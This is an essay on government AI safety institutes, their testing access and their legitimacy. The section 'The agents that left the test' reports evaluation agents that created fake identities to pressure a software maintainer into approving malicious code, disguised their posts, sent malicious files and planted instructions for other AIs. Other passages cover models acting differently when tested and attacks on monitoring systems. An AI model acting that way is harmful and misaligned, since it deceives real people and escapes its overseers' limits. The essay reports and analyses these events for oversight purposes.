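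Even so, the estimate is careful work, and easily good enough to justify advising a hospital not to put off its security updates. It is less suitable for deciding how many months of delay a restriction on closed models would gain, though giving a single number is likely to encourage that use. Measuring the gap in months also leaves out price. At advertised rates, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger.

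### The agents that left the test

In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed how the institute's agents had come to act against real people in July. Staff were comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the companies' filters against hacking.

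On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub. It had looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

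The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the actions belonged to one connected episode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no resulting harm. The maintainer had refused the code, and the institute admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

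The institute was partly responsible for how the agents behaved. In some runs, it had misconfigured the instructions, which wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Staff had not told them to stay off other people's accounts, because they thought this unnecessary with models trained to behave well. No system monitored the runs in real time. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

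The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were publicity stunts for the developers' products. That seems unlikely for the British report, since much of it is about the institute's own mistakes. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three similar incidents in October, in which agents in another organisation's tests probed the research group's site and impersonated staff.

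The institute, whose authority rests on testing dangerous models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months because it could not run them safely. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume, after staff had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how they design tests.

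The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with guidance for everyone who trains or tests such agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to notifying the government. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether "explicit or implicit". Under this definition, the behaviour could still count as a control incident even though the British institute had not forbidden it.

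### Dissidence, and where the scallops stop helping

An institute that publishes a score speaks for a model much as the researchers at Brest spoke for the scallops. The institute's test gave the agents the role of attacking a simulated network and leaving everyone else alone, and in ten runs they did not keep to that role. Callon would probably call this dissidence. The institute then looked for the explanation in the surrounding conditions, as the researchers had done when their collectors stayed empty.

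The comparison fails because the empty collectors undermined the researchers' claim that French larvae anchor, while the agents' misbehaviour supported the British institute's broader claim that such models are dangerous. In its report, the institute calls this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The incident damaged the institute's claim to be reliable, but it also gave the institute a new danger to measure. By late September it had published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models.

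The larvae also did less than the researchers wanted, whereas the agents did more. The agents were still working on their assigned task, and the report can be explained without assuming they had aims of their own. A larva behaves the same way whether or not anyone is counting, but the institute could not establish when its agents were treating the internet as real and when as part of a fictional exercise. In an experiment that April, an agent confined to a sealed environment had worked out the AI Security Institute's name. If models behave differently when they can recognise a test, running more tests of the same kind will not correct the resulting error.

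Star's question about who does the unrecorded work fits the incident better than Callon's vocabulary does. A volunteer or employee on somebody else's software project, who had never agreed to take part in a government experiment, stopped the worst attempt.

### Better than a company's word

One could conclude from this evidence that imperfect state tests are still better than company assurances. The AI Security Institute claims national security expertise, and it has published the weaknesses of its results in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. Companies can be open too, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when they disclosed incidents of their own that summer. But the institute has no model to sell, and it can run the same test on several rival companies' models.

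This conclusion would gain support from a record of cases where an institute found something the developer had missed or played down, and later events or a repeat test proved the institute right. The finding that an institute's testers needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards is a good start. If the institutes' results nearly always matched what companies had already written in their system cards, the tests would add reassurance but little knowledge. Being more reliable than a company's word is in any case a low standard. Meeting it justifies listening to an institute, but not blocking a release because of one score.

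The other conclusion is that whether a risk counts has depended on how easily it can be measured. Drawing on the experience of 16 practitioners, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that evaluations often miss the effects of AI on users and society. Hacking is unusually well suited to testing, and most of the institutes' best-known numbers come from tests of it.

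Ease of measurement seems a poor explanation of which subjects the institutes chose. Biological uplift is slow and expensive to measure, and the interval estimate from the best-known trial included both harm and help, yet biological weapons have stayed near the top of every list. Unequal career advice was easy to measure but dropped off. Ease of measurement may better explain what the institutes know about each subject, since exam scores are available before a model's release and results from laboratory trials come long after.

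Someone could test the stronger claim by ranking harms by recorded damage and comparing that ranking with the effort institutes spend on each. If ease of testing predicted effort better than severity did, that would strongly support the critics. Their case would be weaker if an institute funded slow work on a harm with no convenient score, such as tracking chatbot users' mental health over a year, and its government then acted on the findings.

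## Whether companies and governments can go around the institutes

At the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak said that Britain's new institute would be ready to test the next generation of AI models before companies deployed them in 2024. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs at a hearing that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" (UK Parliament). UKTN (2023) had reported from the summit that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

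In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with UK AISI before releasing them. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, only London-based Google DeepMind had given early access. The institute's first technical results, published that May, came from models that were already public. A committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access in breach of the summit agreement.

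It is unclear whether anyone broke a promise, because the companies had agreed to "work together" with governments on testing new models before release, which a company could honour without handing over every model. Still, Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, and faced no penalty for withholding it from the institute. That launch would have been difficult if the institute had been an obligatory passage point for release.

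Access then improved without any change in the law. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. Officials said companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", and they expected promised legislation to bring in more, but the legislation did not come. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers. The minister replied, in an answer recorded by UK Parliament, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

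In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model. He said he would consider regulation if it seemed the right mechanism. IT Pro's *Reports* adds that he thought only the United States had similar access. Britain therefore had nearly everything it had asked for in 2023, and companies had provided it voluntarily.

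### The American request of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the group it had formed around the first Mythos model. UK AISI did not get to test the model before release, although comparable American organisations did. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute. This claim can only be true of the period after access improved, because Claude 3, also a major model, had earlier been kept from the institute.

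Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly, but on 24 September Politico published a likely reason. It reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and one other person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

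The senior official's reasons were that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That is sensible for a model that finds software flaws, because each flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it. It is less clear why giving British testers access would have threatened those repairs, since the two governments' institutes had tested Kimi K3 together in July.

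The claim about "every" model is also hard to check. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month, as the British government quickly pointed out. American testers may have seen it first, in which case the policy was followed and only delayed Britain's access. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as further models the institute would not get.

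Commentators drew different lessons from Anthropic's decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought Washington now regarded its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on the government's institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and governments should make testing compulsory. But a British law could not easily have solved this problem. It could have stopped Anthropic from selling an untested model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations.

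The dispute ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access without "running afoul" of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

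Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then, so the interruption was probably longer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and suggest that it put more effort into work that doesn't need unreleased models, such as setting requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure.

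Callon's term for what the White House did is interessement, which literally means getting in between. Britain had tied companies to its institute with expertise, staff and software, but none of these stopped the companies from dealing with anyone else. The American government came between the companies and the British testers, who lost access to the models for several weeks. Although the models belonged to private companies that had been willing to share them, a British minister had to persuade officials in Washington to restore access.

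### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The policy that the official mentioned had taken shape in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order's third section sets up a procedure for frontier models, which two law firms, Ropes & Gray and Morrison Foerster, explain in detail:

1. A group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, develops classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The group also sets a threshold. The order gave it until 1 August.
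2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
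5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to repair their systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A launch could therefore have three stages, with the government first, selected organisations second and everyone else last. Foreign testers have no stage of their own, and in September British testers had to wait until after the first stage.

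Every step is voluntary, and under the order nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the president had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it could make American AI less competitive. The firm adds that taking part early might benefit a company, including by giving it some influence over who the trusted partners are. Ropes & Gray expects the procedure to become harder to avoid, because a company that stays out while its competitors join may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation.

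The order changes which part of the government matters most to a company planning a launch. A month earlier, the US centre at NIST had signed or renegotiated testing agreements with five leading developers, and its parent department had promised that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact". Those agreements continued, but the head of the NSA now decides whether a model is covered. The centre's scientists may supply some of the evidence. Ropes & Gray notes that the role went to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST.

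The choice makes practical sense because the NSA knows more than a standards agency about how states break into networks, and it can keep the benchmarks from leaking to developers or enemies. But the NSA may also want early access to new models because it wants powerful hacking tools, which has little to do with safety. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reports that the NSA was already using Mythos while officials were still planning the order.

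Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a pathogen would not become a covered model, and any testing would still fall to the centre under its own agreements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the procedure in August without publishing it, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

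### When Washington did control release

The American government controlled access to two companies' models that June, before the new procedure existed. The Commerce Department first sent Anthropic an export control directive that stopped it from giving its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic then withdrew the models. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, attributes the order to fears about the models' cyber capabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

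Export law suits this purpose because it already exists and is compulsory. Governments wrote it to keep weapons and sensitive technology from leaving the country, and it treats showing something to a foreigner much like shipping it abroad. The disclaimer in the June order does not affect export law because it covers only what its own section of the order authorises.

About two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told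 staff that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. He hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI could in principle have refused. But its executives said the voluntary procedure promised in the order did not exist yet, so there were no agreed terms to follow, and they had just seen a competitor lose access to its foreign customers. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* says working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary" in these conditions, and Semafor calls the reviews "nominally voluntary".

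In July the government's control reportedly extended to the early stages of later releases. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations could use their strongest models for cyber defence. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had started to make this choice itself. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration did so through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

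Both accounts may be accurate. The companies approve their own launches, and no order requires them to accept the government's advice. But OpenAI adopted a launch plan it disliked because officials asked it to, and in September Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which partners could have Mythos 5.1. The July story relies on anonymous sources, but Altman's memo and Anthropic's announcement support the claim that the government had a say in who got the models.

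### Open models and Chinese developers

In August, White House officials told AI companies that the government would review only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to four people familiar with the discussions. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not the open models that Meta and Nvidia develop.

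The exemption for open models covers the type of release that is hardest to undo. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June because of the export directive, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exemption also lets a developer who dislikes the review avoid it legally by giving the model away, though this is expensive. One could defend the exemption on the grounds that the closed models were the most capable, so new dangers would appear in them first. The British institute's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months on hacking gives this some support.

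An institute can test an open model without permission once it is released, but its options for acting on the result are limited. It can warn hospitals and banks, or work on safeguards that developers could build into later models. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of one such safeguard for open protein models, in which developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The method worked, but someone who trains the model further may be able to undo it. In another study the institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

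Chinese developers can avoid both the British and American institutes, as Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3, but they have to satisfy their own government. Since August 2023 China's internet regulator has required security assessments and filings for many generative AI services offered to the public, under standards that cover political content as well as safety. The regulator can keep a service off the Chinese market, so it has more formal power over release than either Western institute. China also has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of existing research organisations launched in February 2025, partly to represent the country in discussions abroad.

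Moving the American tests to the NSA probably makes foreign developers less likely to volunteer for them. Ropes & Gray warns that giving a model to an American intelligence agency for classified evaluation could raise security concerns in a developer's own country and drive American and foreign AI industries apart. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese company showing a model to the NSA, though one might conceivably have shown it to a standards laboratory.

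### Use inside the company

A company can also use a model internally for months without releasing it. Its engineers can have AI agents write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Neither an institute's pre-deployment evaluation nor the June order applies until the company approaches a release.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before it let staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to reproduce in a day. It concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control.

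UK AISI has some access inside the companies, by invitation. In July 2026 it described how one of its teams attacks the monitoring systems that frontier companies use to watch their own agents, to find out what those systems miss. This work addresses the right stage of development, and companies have good reason to want the help. But the company decides which monitors to show, so the institute has even less independence here than in tests before release. The public at least knows when a model has launched, whereas people who don't know that an internal model exists can't tell that the company has declined to have it tested.

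### A yardstick of the companies' own

The institutes test whether a model can do particular dangerous things. AI companies could go around those tests by agreeing on a measure of their models' general ability, such as perplexity, and setting limits on it. To exceed each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the one that actually came next at position *i*, then

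perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have tended to be better at many other tasks.

Perplexity is appealing as a common yardstick because it is easy to calculate, requires no classified knowledge, and produces one number where the institutes' tests produce dozens. Limits on perplexity would also slow development in general, which a list of specific dangers does not do. But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Limiting it might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training could make a model much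 better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting text.

If companies adopted such a measure, they could discuss how dangerous their models were without mentioning hacking or biology, and without asking a government to test anything. They would probably still need outsiders for two jobs. One is choosing the test passages and keeping them secret, because a company could otherwise train its model on them. The other is judging whether the safeguards at each limit are adequate, which seems hard to do without asking what they are supposed to prevent. An institute could do both jobs, but so could METR or a firm of auditors.

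### Release

UK AISI is not an obligatory passage point for release. Whether it tested a model has had little to do with whether the model came out, as a comparison of the main cases shows:

| Model | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Who limited access to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 2024 | No | Nobody |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | US Commerce Department, after release |
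| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Not known | White House, by request |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No | Nobody |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Nobody, as far as is known |

Companies have good reasons to use the institute, but they can do without it. The UK government says that the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and those findings have led companies to repair safeguards. But no company is known to have postponed a launch because a British test was unfinished. When Anthropic went around the institute in September, it received some critical press coverage, but the British government did not criticise it directly, and a spokesperson stressed that the institute still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic".

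The American centre is not an obligatory passage point either, although the government it belongs to comes close. Since June 2026 the makers of the most capable closed American models have needed at least the acquiescence of the White House, the Commerce Department or the NSA to launch them as they wish. No company has yet flatly refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are uncertain, though Anthropic's experience with the export directive gives the others a fairly good idea. This control does not cover open models, Chinese developers or companies' internal use of their own models, and it could weaken if officials lost interest or a court limited the use of export law.

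Critics who say the British institute is too weak usually want Parliament to give it legal powers. Those powers would help in an ordinary disagreement with a company that wants to sell to British customers. They would have helped much less in September, when the obstacle was another government with more power over the same companies.

### Vocabulary

The institutes do better on the second test, though how much better depends on which categories count as their own and which as inherited. Almost everyone who bypassed them in 2026 still talked about the same dangers. The White House justified its request to OpenAI and Anthropic by citing the need to secure computer systems. The June order measures cyber capabilities, and the accord that companies signed in September names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. None of these actors treated discrimination or job losses as a reason to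 hold back a model.

However, the list is older than the institutes, and an intelligence agency would worry about hackers anyway, so the shared categories are weak evidence of the institutes' influence. Officials sometimes judged a model by comparing it with a company's product instead. Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and according to Gold, both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

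Better evidence would be a term or measure that an institute created and others adopted, and there are at least two examples. One is Inspect, the British testing software. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The dispute in September did not stop anyone from running it. Inspect has made British ways of writing tests common, but its users do not depend on the British institute. The software is free and open, so they could develop their own version if the institute closed.

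The other example is the British institute's simulated company network. When The Next Web reported that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, it cited the institute's result for an earlier Mythos on that network to show what that model could do. The article therefore relied on the institute's own test to indicate what the institute was missing.

The NSA's threshold may decide how a company launches a model, but legislators, journalists and foreign governments cannot adopt its benchmarks because they are classified. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether their own models are above the threshold. While the benchmarks remain classified, anyone arguing publicly about how well a model can hack will have to rely on published tests, and the British institute publishes more of them than most. It can keep publishing tests of released models without anyone's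 permission, but for unreleased models it needs the companies to agree and, since September, the US government not to object.

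## What would make the institutes' definition of risk legitimate

The British institute influences how people discuss AI risk even though companies can release models without it. Callon's method cannot settle whether the institute should have that influence, so the standards for judging it have to come from political theory. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) sets out two. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects what the people who live under it want, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which covers how officials work between the vote and the result: whether they are competent and open, answer for their mistakes and listen to outsiders.

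Both scholars were writing about the European Union, where officials settle many technical matters with little involvement from voters, so the scheme suits government testers well. Schmidt also argued that the standards do not compensate for one another equally. Good results can partly make up for the public having little say, which may be why people accept a central bank they cannot vote out as long as it controls inflation. A fair procedure cannot make up for bad results in the same way, but a secret or biased one can discredit good results.

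### Who has a say

Britain's institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. This arrangement passes on information reasonably well. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to MPs on 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the hacking tasks the best models could reliably finish had doubled in length every five months since late 2024. He also described the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the institute's own.

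Parliament has had less influence over which dangers the institute tests for. Peter Kyle announced the narrower focus at a conference in Munich and explained it to MPs ten days later. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee had said the government was concentrating too much on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and to near-term security and societal risks. Kyle's changes followed its advice on opportunities and security, but removed bias from the institute's work.

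In the United States, the president's appointees set the centre's tasks. Voters have some say because they elect the president, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rewrote the centre's purpose in a press statement.

The EU AI Office does best on this standard, at least formally, because the elected European Parliament and the national governments passed the law it enforces. But the detailed list of risks is in the Code of Practice, which appointed experts drafted with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The experts published their drafts, so anyone could see large-scale discrimination move from the main list to the optional one, but this did not give critics the power to stop the change.

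### Whether the procedure is open and fair

The American centre has the most serious procedural problems. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the president's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

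The centre has changed leaders often. Chris Fall replaced the director who lasted four days in April, then resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting head since. The centre's budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, so it depends more on other agencies for staff and secret knowledge.

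The centre did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute in July and draft guidance on measuring uplift in November. But the guidance describes a method, and Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. If a government publishes results about a foreign competitor and withholds those about its own companies, readers will suspect that it chooses which findings to release, even if each finding is accurate. ABC News compares the centre with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards based on it.

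In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Critics worry that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

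Closeness to the head of government cannot be the whole problem, because the British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and still publishes test results. Its report on the July incident also described the institute's own mistakes. Outsiders who suspect political pressure on the institute can check these publications, but they currently have much less to check in Washington.

Britain has a different weakness. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. The institute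 is separate from ARIA, but it also recruits from AI companies, so it has the same need for strict, public rules about such moves.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Executive Order 14409 required a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The White House says it finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days later officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had no plans to publish it. CBS News found on 10 September that the government had still not released it.

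The order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework should set out rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk, and specify which "trusted partners" get early access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

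There is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a developer who saw the questions could train a model to pass or deliberately fail them. That reason does not apply to the terms on which the government handles a company's secrets, or to the grounds for choosing a partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that secrecy also leaves American allies uncertain, presumably including the British officials who lost access to new models in September. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

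Objections have come from people who rarely agree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or even which companies the government had invited. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government set up the process without legislation, legal authority or outside oversight. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on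 AI Testing Framework*.

The complaint about legal authority is weaker than the one about secrecy if the process really is voluntary, because a government needs little authority to ask a company for a favour. It needs much more if companies expect punishment for refusing, and the export controls on Anthropic's models in June gave them some reason to expect it.

Another objection is that one official both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, raises this about the head of the NSA, who has both roles under the order. Liu argues that nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch an error. The British institute also writes the tests it runs, but it has no power to act on the scores, so a mistake does less damage. In Europe, the Commission oversaw the writing of the Code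 and enforces the Act, but a company can challenge a fine in court.

### Whether the results serve the public

Nobody has shown that an institute has reduced the harm AI does. Even a very successful institute would find this hard to show, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. The British institute can point to safeguards that companies repaired after its tests and warnings that helped hospitals and businesses prepare. That is useful, but it depends on companies agreeing with the findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company assess a model differently.

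The American centre may be doing equally useful work in private, but the public cannot credit it with results it has not seen. This is one way a secretive procedure damages the other two kinds of legitimacy. In Europe, the clearest sign of success would be a company changing or delaying a model because of the AI Office's assessment.

All these examples concern dangers already on the lists. An institute could perform well on all of them and still serve the public badly if people mainly wanted protection from something else.

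### What people worry about

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and asked 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned about four possible effects of AI:

| Concern | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
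| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Only some of the official lists ever included bias, and only the European Code still does, as an optional item. The experts in this survey were exactly as concerned about bias as the public, so it is hard to explain the institutes' omission by saying that experts know better. That explanation is more plausible for jobs, where the gap between experts and the public was 31 points.

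British answers overlap more with the work of the country's AI safety institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). When asked about harms they had come across, 61% mentioned false information, 58% financial fraud and 58% deepfakes. The safety institute covers some of these harms, since it studies fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In the survey, 88% also thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power the safety institute does not have.

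Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The public can apparently hold both worries at once, but the result doesn't show that officials with a fixed budget can do the same.

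People answer surveys before they have had much chance to think about the subject. During the week of the Bletchley summit, a small organisation called Connected by Data convened eleven members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. They attended public events around the summit and discussed what they heard. Among other things, they recommended a system of AI governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions. They were asking for a continuing role as well as particular protections, though a panel of eleven cannot establish how a country ranks risks.

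These studies also came before Claude Mythos Preview and before AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, so people may now worry more about hacking and loss of control. Worry is a poor measure of severity in any case. Someone who has received a fake video has direct evidence of that harm, but ordinary people cannot find out whether a model could help make a virus. Experts therefore have a good claim to estimate how likely each harm is, but a much weaker claim to decide how much a lost job matters compared with a small chance of an epidemic.

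### How far each reform would satisfy each view

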